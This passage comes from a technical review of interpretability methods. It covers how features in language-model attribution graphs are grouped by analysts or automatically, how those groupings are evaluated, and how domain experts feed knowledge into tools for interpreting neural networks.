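One analyst puts the second and third features into a group called "Texas". This group supplies 0.7 of the input and "Dallas" supplies 0.1, so a reader would conclude that the model mostly works through the state. Another analyst puts the first and second features into "Texan cities" and leaves the third as "state of Texas". The cities then supply 0.5 and the state 0.3, so a reader would conclude that the model mostly goes directly from one Texan city to another. Both analysts label the same network accurately, but their groupings lead to different conclusions. To show how much a conclusion depends on the grouping, an analyst could publish the members of each group and say whether the conclusion still holds when the doubtful features are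 moved to another group.

The analyst also chooses the number of groups. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) examined 15 graphs that people had labelled for the *circuit-tracer* project, which averaged 6.6 groups of about five features each. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) use eight groups for the capitals question in Llama 3.1 8B, including "say Austin" and "say a location", neither of which is in the Gemma diagram. Because the models differ, it is impossible to tell how much of the difference in groups comes from the networks and how much from the analysts.

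The diagram leaves out most nodes. At the pruning level that Patel and colleagues used for their comparison, a graph had about 585 features, while people had grouped about 34. Some of the rest are necessary but uninteresting, such as features that indicate that a prompt is about arithmetic. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not measure how much of an answer their simplified diagrams explain, because the diagrams often omit such features. This is reasonable for an illustration, but a reader can't tell from the diagram whether it covers most of the computation or a small part of it.

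### What a graph costs

Patel and colleagues say that fully labelling a graph takes one to two researcher-hours. The figure comes from Lindsey and colleagues, who say that someone with a trained eye can often spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one to two hours. Testing the explanation takes extra time.

Getting a useful graph takes longer on average, because Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If the failures took as long as the successes, each useful graph would take four to eight hours. The failures may well be quicker, since an analyst can give up early, but Lindsey and colleagues designed the method, and a newcomer would probably be slower.

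At this rate, a team can study dozens of answers but not thousands. Patel and colleagues had a language model form the supernodes instead, at a cost of a few cents to about 60 cents per graph.

### Why the model looked where it did

Fixed attention patterns make the edges simple to compute, but they leave part of the model unexplained. The graph can show that information about Texas moved from "Dallas" to the end of the prompt, but not why the model attended to "Dallas" instead of another word.

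This hardly matters for the capitals question, but in other cases it removes everything of interest. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt", and the model continued with "Sally". The graph correctly attributes this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't explain how the model picked out that word. Attention probably located the earlier "Aunt" and copied the word after it.

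The analysts had the same problem with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The model correctly chose B, 1945. The graph attributes this choice to a feature that is active on the text after "(B)", but it doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer. Working by hand, without help from the graph, the analysts found three features that respond to correct options, and interventions showed that these features were important.

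Explaining attention is harder because it depends on pairs of features, one at the token that attends and one at the token it attends to. With around a hundred active features per token, there are about 10,000 pairs to consider for every two tokens. Hanna and colleagues cite a later extension by Kamath and colleagues (2025) that adds attention to the graphs. As of August 2025, according to *The Circuits Research Landscape*, nobody had reproduced it on an open model. Neuronpedia has since added a field for attention features to its graph file format, with a set for an open Llama model as the example. Public tools are therefore starting to include attention, but the standard graphs and the neuron graphs of *ADAG* still hold it fixed.

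### Where the trail stops

Error nodes cause trouble mainly on unusual prompts, because a transcoder imitates the model best on text like its training data. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware in a prompt with scrambled spelling and capitals, and it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. This is a serious weakness for safety work, since people who try to get around a model's safeguards often write unusual prompts.

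Larger transcoders help, but even the largest one for Haiku, with 30 million features, missed about 22% of the MLPs' output by a normalised measure of error. Lindsey and colleagues write in *The Circuits Research Landscape* that error nodes are often too common for them to trace the important steps.

Graphs of neurons, like those in *ADAG*, have no error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues found neurons clearly worse than transcoders on all their measures, but they used a different attribution method, and the choice of method strongly affected results in the tests on grammar. Neuron graphs now look like a reasonable choice when a transcoder graph is full of error nodes, although the analyst then has to deal with any polysemantic neurons that appear.

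The graph also omits inactive features, and this gap is harder to notice. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which are active by default when someone asks it a question. A familiar name suppresses them. To explain why the model made up an answer, the analyst needs to know what switched these features off. Lindsey and colleagues found the features by comparing a question about Michael Jordan with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin. The comparison works well if the analyst already suspects that something is missing and can think of a suitable second prompt.

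### From one prompt to a general rule

A prompt attribution graph records one run of a model. In *The Circuits Research Landscape*, Lindsey and colleagues compare it to an execution trace, the log of a single run of a program. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39 without showing how it adds numbers in general. The paper cites evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them by something like trigonometry, but graphs of the same task show many separate features for particular combinations of digits.

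Comparing graphs by hand is difficult because similar prompts can activate different features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all twelve. Two graphs of the same behaviour may therefore share few nodes, even if the model works in much the same way both times.

One way around this is to ignore the prompts and look at the fixed weights between features. Ameisen and colleagues did this for addition, using only features that are active on arithmetic, and most of the connections made sense. Without that restriction, many of the strongest connections link features that are never active together, so they don't affect what the model does.

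*ADAG* instead pools the graphs of several related prompts. Arora and colleagues record which words of each prompt activate a neuron and which answers the neuron promotes. They then group neurons that behave alike on average over the prompts where both neurons appear. The groups therefore depend less on the details of one question. But somebody still has to decide which prompts belong together, and a set of questions about American states can't show whether the model handles countries the same way.

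## Letting a language model do the grouping

Grouping the nodes of a prompt attribution graph by hand is slow, and two careful analysts can group the same nodes differently. Three recent methods automate this step. ADAG, from Arora and colleagues, compares what units do in the graph. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) compares how units respond to new prompts. Patel and colleagues give a language model written descriptions of the units and ask it to group them.

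| Method | Input | How it forms groups | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAG | Neuron graphs for a set of related prompts | Clusters neurons that respond to the same words and affect the same answers | A group for every neuron, with two descriptions and a label per group |
| Probe prompting | One graph of transcoder features and four or five extra prompts | Gives each feature a role and a name by fixed rules, then merges those that match | Named groups, with inconsistent features left out |
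| Grouping by description | One graph, with text examples and promoted words for each feature | Has GPT-5 mini describe each feature and then sort the descriptions | About seven or eight named groups, with irrelevant features left out |

Only Patel and colleagues use a language model to form the groups. ADAG uses language models to describe groups that have already been formed, and probe prompting uses one to write the extra prompts.

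### Clustering neurons by their attribution profiles

ADAG summarises each neuron with an attribution profile, which consists of two lists of numbers for every prompt. If the neuron's activation is *m*, the numbers representing token *t* are *x<sub>t</sub>*, and the model's score for a possible next token *k* is *y<sub>k</sub>*, the entries are

$$u_t = x_t \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_t} \qquad v_k = m \cdot \frac{\partial y_k}{\partial m}$$

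The first list estimates how much each word of the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation. The second estimates how much the neuron contributed to each possible answer. Arora and colleagues prefer these lists to the usual dashboard of example texts because a neuron's activation often depends on distant words. In Llama 3.1 8B, the eight preceding tokens account well for a neuron's activation only in the first three layers.

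To compare neurons *i* and *j*, ADAG calculates

$$S_{ij} = \frac{1}{|C_{ij}|} \sum_{c \in C_{ij}} \frac{2\,a_c\,b_c}{a_c + b_c}$$

$$a_c = \max(0, \cos(u_i, u_j)) \qquad b_c = \max(0, \cos(v_i, v_j))$$

where *C<sub>ij</sub>* is the set of prompts on which both neurons appear in the graph, and cos is the cosine similarity of their lists on prompt *c*. If they never appear together, the score is zero. The fraction is the harmonic mean of the two similarities, which is high only when both are high. Here are three invented comparisons on a single prompt:

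| The two neurons | Input similarity | Output similarity | Plain average | ADAG's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to the same words and promote the same answers | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Respond to the same words but mostly affect different answers | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Respond to the same words with opposite effects on the answers | 0.9 | −0.8 | 0.05 | 0 |

Keeping neurons with opposite effects apart matters because their effects would cancel when the analyst steers the group. With 16 groups on the capitals questions, 0.1% of the pairs inside a group had opposite effects on every answer, compared with 14.4% for standard k-means clustering of the same profiles. One weakness is that the average covers only shared prompts, so two neurons that agree on their only shared prompt can score as high as two that agree on fifty.

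ADAG then treats the scores as the strengths of links in a network and applies spectral clustering, which looks for sets of neurons linked strongly to each other and weakly to the rest. The analyst still has to choose the number of groups. Arora and colleagues used 64 for the capitals questions, 20 for a set of medical prompts and 256 for addition.

To describe a group, one language model writes up to 20 candidate descriptions from the averaged profiles. A second model predicts the profile from each description alone, and ADAG keeps the description that gives the most accurate predictions. On eight groups that people had formed, the model's descriptions of the input predicted about as well as an expert's (correlations of 0.77 and 0.78). Its descriptions of the output predicted better than the expert's (0.81 against 0.65). But the model had an advantage, because the score used for this comparison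 was also used to pick the best of its attempts.

Some groups had the effects their labels suggest. Llama 3.1 8B originally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5% on the Dallas question. Setting the "Dallas Texas" group to zero cut this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Setting "capital city first token" to zero made the model answer "Texas".

The medical example is a harder test. A user complains about "ridiculous" advice, says that five pills are left over from breakfast, and is in a rush. In 28% of sampled replies, the model gave harmful advice, such as taking all the pills at once. Changing the activations of groups of neurons helps explain why the prompt leads to harmful advice. Removing a group of 13 neurons labelled "pills safety redirect" raised the rate to 88%. Doubling the activations of a group that responds to the word "ridiculous" raised the rate to 90%, and removing that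 group lowered it to 12%.

ADAG gave other groups in the same experiment misleading labels, even though those groups affected the model's behavior. Removing the group labeled "medication safety deflection" should have made the model less safe, but the harmful replies disappeared. Harmful replies rose to 66% when "safety refusal trigger" was doubled, which should have made the model safer. An analyst who relied on these labels would have steered the model the wrong way.

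### Asking features more questions

A feature that is active on "is" in the Dallas prompt could detect the word "is" or help the model produce the next word, and one prompt isn't enough to tell which. Birardi and Paulo therefore have a language model write a few probe prompts about the same concepts, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin" and "A state in the United States is Texas". They then record where each feature is most active across all of these prompts.

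Fixed rules then assign each feature a role. A feature that always peaks on one particular word is a detector for that word. A feature in layer 7 or later that peaks on function words such as "is" and "the" is a "say X" feature, and the program names it after the nearest content word within seven tokens. For example, one feature in layer 20 was weakly active on "is" in the Dallas prompt but peaked on "the" in "is the capital city", so it went into the "Say (capital)" group. A feature whose activity is spread across the prompt stands for a relation, and most of the rest represent a broader concept.

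An analyst can trace every assignment back to a rule and change it. The assignments also depend little on the exact thresholds, since moving any of the four main ones by 10% changed the role of at most 1.5% of features. The word list is more of a problem. It contains 87 English function words, and the program produced incoherent results on a French prompt until Birardi and Paulo added French ones.

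For the Dallas prompt, the program put 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups. The resulting graph had a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53, compared with 0.70 and 0.30 for the published human version. These differences are weak evidence about the quality of the grouping, because both scores depend on which features the graph includes, and the human version has only 21.

Swapping one answer for another is a better test. Birardi and Paulo weaken the groups for Indiana and its capital and strengthen those for Minnesota, which changes the model's answer from "Indianapolis" to "St", the start of Saint Paul. They compare this with steering the same number of random features from the same layers, and with steering the most influential features in the graph.

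| Question | Pairs | Named groups | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a state | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Author of a book | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founder of a company | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First name of a painter | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The groups clearly capture something that influence alone doesn't. But these percentages count a pair as a success if any of several combinations of groups and strengths worked. With all the groups at the standard strength, the success rate for state capitals was about 31%. The best setting also differed from pair to pair, so an analyst can't expect a named group to work the first time.

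Birardi and Paulo also used the swaps to compare their automatic groups with human ones. They tried to change the answer for each of the other 49 states to Austin, using either the automatic or the human groups for Texas. The automatic groups succeeded for 40 states and the human groups for 38, but attempts with the automatic groups strengthened about 96 features on average, compared with 4 for the human groups. When they shuffled the labels on the human features, no swap worked.

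Some groups were too broad. In one swap from Vermont to Kansas, strengthening the Kansas groups produced "Hutchinson", a city in Kansas, instead of the capital, Topeka. The features seemed to represent Kansas cities in general.

### Sorting the descriptions

Patel and colleagues use the simplest method. For each transcoder feature in a Gemma-2-2B graph, GPT-5 mini sees five passages that activate it and the words it promotes and suppresses most, and writes a description of 10 to 35 words. It then forms the groups in three phases:

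1. It reads the descriptions of the 50 most influential features, proposes groups and names them.
2. It reads the rest in batches of 50 and adds each feature to a group or leaves it out. It rarely starts a new group.
3. It reviews the result, merging groups that mean the same thing, dropping irrelevant ones and moving misplaced features.

In every phase, GPT-5 mini also receives the original prompt and the model's three most likely answers. Its instructions limit names to five words, keep "say Texas" separate from "Texas", and exclude features that respond only to grammar. The cost rises with the size of the graph, from about $0.05 for graphs of 40 to 80 features to about $0.60 for the largest.

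The method ignores where a feature is active and how the features are connected, although human analysts use both. The published Dallas grouping separated Texas features on "Dallas" from those on the last word of the prompt, which this method can't do.

### Are the groups as good as human ones?

Patel and colleagues compared their groups with the human ones in the 15 labelled *circuit-tracer* graphs. They had a language model summarise the descriptions of each group's members, then used the summary in two tests. In feature detection, a judge model receives ten feature descriptions and must pick the one that belongs to the group. In text detection, it receives ten passages and must pick the five that activate members of the group.

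| Groups | Feature detection | Text detection | Features grouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% | 33.7 |
| Automatic, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 26.9 |
| Automatic, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 207.5 |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% | not reported |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% | not applicable |

The automatic groups' lead in feature detection is not good evidence that they are better. GPT-5 mini grouped features with similar descriptions, and such groups score higher on this test. A person might group two features because they feed the same later feature, even if their descriptions have little in common, and would score lower for it. Patel and colleagues got the same ordering with two other judge models, so the lead is unlikely to come from GPT-5 mini scoring its own groups higher. But the other judges were given the same descriptions, so groups with similar descriptions still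 had an advantage.

The program scores 81.9% with the top 200 features and 93.4% with all of them, but the increase probably comes mostly from easier questions. The wrong options come from features outside the groups. When the program considers only the top 200, many suitable features stay outside and make convincing wrong options. After it has sorted every feature, the wrong options are ones it has already rejected as irrelevant. The people grouped far fewer features, so their score should be compared with the program's top-50 result.

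Text detection is a fairer test because the judge has to recognise actual passages. On this test, the top-50 groups and the human groups tie. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 as judges, the human groups scored slightly higher than the automatic groups for all features, by about one point. This suggests that the automatic groups are about as coherent as the human ones. Neither test uses the names that people gave their groups, so neither can be used to compare how informative the names are.

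Patel and colleagues also asked 100 questions about capitals, half with a state as the intermediate step and half with a country. The program produced a group for the correct state or country in 97 cases. In two of the other three, the program missed relevant features that were in the graph, and in the third, the graph had no relevant features.

GPT-5 mini receives both the question and the answer, and it can link Dallas to Texas without the feature descriptions, so it could infer that a Texas group should exist. Patel and colleagues instruct it to take names only from the feature descriptions, but their instructions also mention California and neighbouring states, which suggests that they developed them with such questions in mind.

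This makes the steering check more important, because a good guess at a group's name would not make its features affect the answer. Setting the intermediate group to zero generally lowered the probability of the correct capital, and doubling the group generally raised that probability. This held both for questions the model had answered correctly and for those it had got wrong. The groups therefore contain features that affect the answer. Steering equally influential features from outside the group would show how much of the effect is specific to the state or country.

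### Coherent groups that explain nothing

The limits of sorting descriptions became clear with arithmetic. Work on Claude 3.5 Haiku had found two parallel routes for addition, one that estimates the size of the sum and one that works out the last digit. Patel and colleagues ran their program on about 200 additions to see whether it would find anything similar in Gemma-2-2B.

The language model mostly named groups after visible tokens. Its groups for "114+405=" and "60+90=" included "plus sign", "digit tokens", "year digits" and "digits and currency". Of 1,885 groups across all the graphs, 65% were named for visible tokens, 29% for producing some number, and only 12 groups for a step in the calculation.

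These groups still scored 87% on feature detection and 70% on text detection in a sample of 20 graphs. A group of features for digits is coherent, but anyone could have listed the digits without looking inside the model. Patel and colleagues conclude that their scores measure coherence, not insight. High scores on the 15 human-annotated graphs likewise don't show that either set of groups explains the answer.

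The descriptions are a likely cause. They are based on ordinary web text, where a feature that helps with sums ending in 5 may mostly appear in dates and prices. GPT-5 mini can't group features by their role in addition if no description mentions that role.

ADAG avoids this by using the features' behaviour on the task. Arora and colleagues ran it on 10,000 additions and found groups with much more informative labels, such as sums near 42 and even sums. However, the labels describe when a group is active better than they describe what it does. When the researchers removed or doubled each group in turn on 18 + 24, the model's top answer was always 42. Its probability was 93.8% with the "sums near 42" group removed and 89.1% with it doubled, the reverse of what the label suggests. Many groups may contribute to the sum without any single one deciding it, but the experiment can't confirm that.

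The description method also worked poorly on neurons. On the capitals questions, it placed 60.2% of transcoder features in groups but only 21.6% of neurons. For Burlington, it found a Vermont group among the features but none among the neurons. Patel and colleagues suggest that many neurons don't represent a clear concept. But they kept about 148 neurons per graph and only 45 features, so the neuron graphs probably contained more units of little importance. Attribution profiles look like the better choice for neurons, at least when the analyst has a set of related prompts.

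### Checking against more than human labels

Agreement with groupings made by people is a weak standard because those groupings may be wrong. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent that runs experiments on attention heads, the separate parts of an attention layer, and then groups the heads by its own descriptions. One head had been labeled in published work as attending to the previous word, but the agent disagreed. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages, the previous word received the most attention only 42% of the time.

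Agreement can also come from the model remembering published results. When asked about one well-known circuit, Claude Opus 4.1, the model behind the agent, listed the heads and their roles without running an experiment. The Dallas question has appeared in several papers, so a language model that finds the expected groups for it may be repeating what it has read.

Haklay and colleagues propose a way to score groupings without human labels. They swap the weights of two heads and measure how much the model's predictions change. The change should be small if the heads do the same job. A silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1, is high when heads are more interchangeable within groups than between them. Across five tasks, expert groups scored between 0.02 and 0.21, random groups between −0.28 and −0.18, and the agent's groups averaged between −0.13 and 0.07. Groups based on descriptions were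 therefore better than chance but usually worse than the experts'. The results varied a lot between runs, and the agent's best run sometimes beat the experts. An analyst could run the grouping several times and keep the version that scores best on a test like this.

Another solution is to use networks whose workings are already known. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, used 84 small networks trained to follow known programs, with 163 parts whose roles they could look up. Their agent observes a part, proposes what it does, and tests the idea by changing the part's activity. The best of four language models chose the correct role from a list of five for 79% of the parts, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common role. Describing a role in their own words was harder for the models, and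 the top score was 0.59 out of 1.

The stronger models usually started with reasonable ideas but made mistakes when testing them. Some test plans were incomplete, and only about half of GPT-5.4's attempts to run code succeeded. These networks average about two parts each, far fewer than a graph with hundreds of features. Still, the result suggests that people should check the tests most carefully, because proposing a plausible name is easier for a language model than testing it.

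### From a thousand graphs to two

Because grouping with a language model is cheap, researchers can look for interesting behaviour without choosing a question first. Patel and colleagues took 1,000 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia. They kept only places where Gemma-2-2B's top prediction was the real next word, with a probability of at most 80%, and excluded words like "the" that would make dull graphs. Grouping all of them with a language model would cost around $50, while doing it by hand would take at least 1,000 hours.

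GPT-5.4 then rated every graph from 1 to 10 on five questions:

- Does it contain an intermediate step that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer?
- Does the model consider competing answers?
- Do the main groups represent something more abstract than the words in the prompt?
- Is the route to the answer unexpected?
- Is there anything else worth a researcher's attention?

The ratings reduced the 1,000 graphs to ten. Patel and colleagues reviewed these themselves and found two interesting. In one, the prompt was "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" and the model continued with "Fork". Groups for rivers and streams were active although the prompt doesn't mention water. When they let the model write more, it produced "Fork of the Flathead River", and they suggest it was planning ahead. In the other, a sentence about a film ended in "won the Academy Award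 for Best". The graph had separate groups for animation, documentaries and other categories, as if the model were preparing several answers at once.

Both are ideas for the analyst to test. "North Fork" is a common name for a river, so river features might be active only because they help the model choose "Fork", not because it is planning the words after it. The analyst could check by suppressing the river groups after the model has written "Fork" and seeing whether it still names a river. The Academy Award graph is less surprising, since a model whose prediction of the next category is uncertain would be expected to have features for several.

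Nobody knows how many good graphs the screening missed. Reviewing ten random graphs alongside the ten selected ones would give a first idea of whether the ratings help, but estimating how many good graphs were missed would take a larger sample. The two stages are also in tension, because GPT-5 mini is instructed to drop groups with no clear connection to the prompt or the answer, while the screening is meant to find unexpected connections. GPT-5.4 receives some individual feature descriptions as well as the groups, but a strange and important group could still be dropped before GPT-5.4 rates the graph.

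The analyst therefore does less sorting and more checking. Someone still has to choose the prompts, decide what counts as interesting, and inspect the features in any group the explanation depends on. Steering those groups and looking for features the program left out is probably the best use of the time saved. For a question like addition, where the descriptions don't capture what the features do, the analyst may have to redo the grouping by hand.

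## How expert knowledge enters the analysis

Automated grouping fails when the descriptions leave out what matters about a unit. This is likely in specialist fields, where noticing the right thing takes years of training. In a mammogram, most people would see a white patch with a spiky outline, while a radiologist would recognise spiculation, a common sign of cancer. Interactive tools let experts add this kind of knowledge at five points:

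| Where knowledge enters | Example |
|---|---|
| Choosing the question | A chemist asks whether a network separates molecules with rings from molecules with chains |
| Judging whether a unit is meaningful | A radiologist decides whether a unit's image patches show anything recognisable |
| Naming and merging units | A radiologist gives several neurons the label "calcified vessels" |
| Spotting what is missing or wrong | A developer notices that a road-scene model misses obstacles in the shade |
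| Changing the data or the model | The developer adds artificial shadows to the training images |

An expert's mistakes can enter at the same points, and most of the studies of these tools did not check for them.

### Radiologists naming units

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (*DeepMiner*, 2018) asked a radiologist and a medical physicist to name units in a network that sorts patches of mammograms into normal, benign and malignant. The network's last convolutional layer has 2,048 units, too many to label, so the team scored each unit by multiplying its largest activation in an image by the weight that connects it to the predicted class. For each class, they kept the 20 units that most often scored highly. These 60 units are 3% of the layer, but the 20 for the malignant class filled 76% of the top eight places across the test images, compared with 70% for the benign class and 59% for the normal class.

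For each unit, the experts saw dozens of patches that activated it strongly and could look at the mammogram each patch came from. They said whether the patches showed anything recognisable and, if so, described it and how it related to breast cancer. At least one expert recognised something for 45 of the 60 units. Their descriptions included "spiculation" and "benign vascular calcifications", although the network was trained with only the three class labels.

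"At least one expert" is a lenient standard, because the count would be 45 whether the two experts gave the same names to all 45 units or never named the same unit. An earlier study, *Expert identification of visual primitives used by CNNs during mammogram classification* (Wu, Peck and colleagues, 2018), compared 134 units from four networks with BI-RADS, the standard vocabulary for mammogram reports. Many units showed a single known phenomenon, but some mixed masses with calcifications, and others had no clear connection with cancer. The three experts who labelled the units also co-wrote the paper. Neither study reports how often its experts agreed.

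DeepMiner uses the experts' names for units to explain new predictions. It finds the eight units that most influenced a prediction and shows up to five that have names. In one case, the network classified a benign mass as malignant, but the most influential unit was one the experts had labelled as calcified vessels, a benign finding. A radiologist who saw this would have a reason to doubt the prediction. However, the display leaves out units that the experts couldn't name, even if those units had more influence than the named ones, so a reader could conclude that the network relied only on accepted medical signs. Listing the missing units as "unknown" would avoid this.

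Wu and colleagues also compared the names with the radiologists' original reports, using a measure of word similarity. The most influential unit scored 0.627 on average, and the top eight scored 0.533. But they give no score for names paired with the wrong reports, and mammogram reports share much of their vocabulary, so it is hard to say whether 0.627 is high.

### Labelling while working

In *An Interactive Interpretability System for Breast Cancer Screening with Deep Learning*, Lu and Perer (2022) criticise DeepMiner for its "huge time overhead", because radiologists must finish labelling before anyone can use it. Although there are only sixty units to label, the labels apply to one trained network, so a hospital that retrains its model would have to start again. Neither team reports how long labelling takes.

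In Lu and Perer's tool, radiologists add labels gradually as they read mammograms. To check whether the network detected something, a radiologist draws a region around it. The tool compares this region with the area where each neuron is strongly active, using the same overlap measure as NeuroCartography (the shared area divided by the total area the two cover). If the region covers 100 small squares, the neuron's area covers 80 and they share 30, the score is 30/150, or 0.2. The tool highlights neurons that score above 0.2. The radiologist checks the images that activate these neurons most, then gives neurons that detect the same thing a common label. For later images, the tool compares the average activation of the neurons under each label.

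This spreads out the work, but it changes which neurons get labels. Radiologists draw regions around things they already consider important, so a neuron that responds to a mark left by the scanner would probably never get a label. With DeepMiner's ranking, an expert would see that neuron if it often influenced predictions. So it seems better to label a short ranked list first and add the rest during normal work. Lu and Perer acknowledge that their system lacks extensive evaluation, so nobody knows whether radiologists would keep labelling with patients waiting.

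### Teaching the tool a concept

A concept that matters to an expert may not match any single unit. *Human-in-the-loop Extraction of Interpretable Concepts in Deep Learning Models* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2021) presents ConceptExtract, a tool that lets the user define a concept with examples. The tool cuts photographs into patches and arranges them so that patches the network represents similarly are close together. The user picks four or five patches that contain the concept and as many that don't. The tool trains a small detector on the network's activations for those patches, which takes about 50 seconds. The detector gives each remaining patch a score from 0 to 1. The user looks for patches that the detector got confidently wrong, adds them as examples and retrains it.

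To find out whether the concept matters for a class, ConceptExtract uses a method called TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors). TCAV finds the direction *v* that separates the network's activations on the concept's examples from its activations on other images. It then calculates

$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{\text{number of class images where } \frac{\partial y}{\partial a} \cdot v > 0}{\text{number of class images}}$$

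where *a* is the list of activations and *y* is the network's score for the class. If a small step towards "human face" would raise the "tench" score for 160 of 200 tench photographs, the result is 0.8. The measure counts only the direction of the effect, so a concept with a tiny positive effect on every photograph scores 1.

Zhao and colleagues used TCAV and found that human faces were highly relevant to "tench" in ResNet-101. This supports what Hohman and colleagues concluded from their class attribution graph, which, unlike TCAV, doesn't use the network's score for "tench". The two studies looked at different networks, which suggests that the association between faces and "tench" comes from the training photographs.

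Their second case went as far as changing the data. A model for self-driving cars had to find lost cargo on the road, and a user noticed that it sometimes missed objects under a tree's shadow. To see whether this was a coincidence, the user trained a "shadow" detector and took the images containing its 50 highest-scoring patches. The model did worse on these than on images containing other concepts. The team then added artificial shadows to the training images. They measured success by the same kind of overlap, here between the predicted and true areas:

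| Model | Lost cargo before | Lost cargo after | Road before | Road after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-FCN | 50.6% | 53.1% | 75.8% | 83.6% |
| DeepLabV3+ | 57.4% | 58.6% | 82.8% | 82.8% |

The user's observation led to a change that helped, though the gains on lost cargo are small. Zhao and colleagues don't compare the shadows with another alteration, such as random changes in brightness, so some of the improvement may come from more varied training data in general.

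The researchers tested whether the users' choices of patches improved the concept detector. In the comparison version, an algorithm picked the patches that the detector was least sure about, which is the usual method. Detectors trained on the users' choices were more precise for both concepts tested, "standard objects" and toy cars. But the users had also marked where the concept was in a patch, and the comparison version had no such marks. The result shows that human input helped, but not whether the choosing or the marking was responsible.

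A detector can also fail because the network doesn't represent the concept well, even when the expert's examples are good. About half of the top 50 patches for "dogs" were correct with activations from a network trained to find lost cargo, compared with about 90% with activations from VGG-16, which was trained to classify many kinds of object.

### Looking behind a summary

*LatentFlow* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for interpreting networks that predict a molecule's properties from its graph of atoms and bonds. The tool groups molecules by the network's activity at each layer and stage of training, and shows how they move between groups. Experts can upload their own labels, or draw part of a molecule to highlight every molecule that contains it.

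A computational chemist used the tool on a network that predicts how well molecules dissolve in water. The chemist began with a familiar distinction between aryl molecules, which contain rings such as benzene, and alkyl molecules, which are mostly chains. Early in training, the network's groups matched these labels closely. By the end, the network mixed the two types and arranged the molecules by solubility. The chemist could tell when the network had reorganised because the labels stopped fitting. The early match may not reflect learning, though. The inputs to such networks usually record which atoms belong to aromatic rings, so even a barely trained network might separate the two types.

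The chemist then looked for what the molecules in each final group had in common. LatentFlow's summary, which shows the pieces shared by the molecules closest to each group's centre, listed chain-like pieces for the more soluble group and rings with chlorine for the less soluble one. This looked like the old distinction and didn't explain the difference in solubility. The chemist then opened the individual molecules and saw that the more soluble ones were small and simple, while the others were larger and consistently contained halogens, the family of elements that includes chlorine. The summary had already listed chlorine, but the chemist recognised its importance only after looking at the molecules.

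Size and halogens are a sensible explanation because both are known to affect solubility. For the same reason, any grouping by solubility would tend to separate large halogenated molecules from small simple ones, even if the network used other information. The chemist could test the explanation on pairs of molecules that differ only in a chlorine atom.

In another case, the chemist compared two networks that predict how selective a catalyst is. One was trained on a single three-dimensional shape per molecule and the other on several. The chemist drew a phosphite, a phosphorus atom bonded to oxygen atoms, to search for molecules containing it. Almost all of these molecules were in one group in the first network but were spread over several in the second, so the second network seems to rely less on this structure. Someone without the chemist's training would have been unlikely to think of this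 search.

The same chemist met the developers twice a week for five months and carried out both case studies. The meetings probably made LatentFlow better suited to a chemist's work, but the case studies don't show that another chemist would find the tool useful or reach the same conclusions. Liu and colleagues also warn that the results depend on the grouping method and that the summaries can hide unusual molecules.

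### Rearranging a model's representation

*Human in the Latent Loop*, or HILL (Geissler, Krupp and colleagues, 2025), lets people change the network directly. During training, it shows the user a two-dimensional picture of the network's representation, with one point per input and one colour per class. The user can drag single points or whole classes. The tool measures how the user moved the centre of each class, how tightly the points now sit together, and how far apart the classes are. It then trains the network to reduce both its classification errors and its distance from the user's arrangement.

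Fourteen people tried this on a set of small photographs and on data from wearable sensors, intervening at four points during training. Compared with ordinary training, the best runs raised accuracy by 1.6 percentage points to 87.3% on the photographs and by about 2.2 points to 75% on the sensor data. Every participant's model was more accurate than the ordinary one.

These gains may have little to do with what the participants knew. Some pulled similar classes apart, while others moved them together, and one participant deliberately reversed an earlier strategy. If nearly everything people tried worked, the benefit could come from the extra training target, which pushes the model to form tidy, separate groups. Geissler and colleagues don't report a run with automatic or random rearrangements, which would settle the question. The participants also saw the model's accuracy after each round,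 measured on the same data as the final results, so the scores may be slightly too high.

Geissler and colleagues warn that guidance can turn into manipulation if the model starts to copy the user's beliefs. If someone moves "bird" away from "airplane" and the network learns to keep them apart, an analyst can't use the new picture as evidence that the network had found this distinction in the data.

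### What 184 systems report

Xing, Beaucamp and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding How Humans Inject Knowledge into Machine Learning Workflows through Visual Analytics*, surveyed 184 systems presented at IEEE VIS, the main visualisation conference, between 2016 and 2025. They recorded whether each paper describes someone acting on what they learned:

| What the paper reports | Systems | Share |
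|---|---|---|
| Actions taken in the tool | 111 | 60.3% |
| Actions taken outside the tool | 23 | 12.5% |
| Actions that the authors only envisage | 22 | 12.0% |
| No action | 28 | 15.2% |

They also describe five main pathways from a person's knowledge to the model. The groups overlap because one system can fit several.

**Steering development** is the largest group, with 118 systems. The paper gives its share as 80%, but 118 of 184 is 64%. Users mostly look at a model's evaluation results, then change its training settings (the most common action), input features or data.

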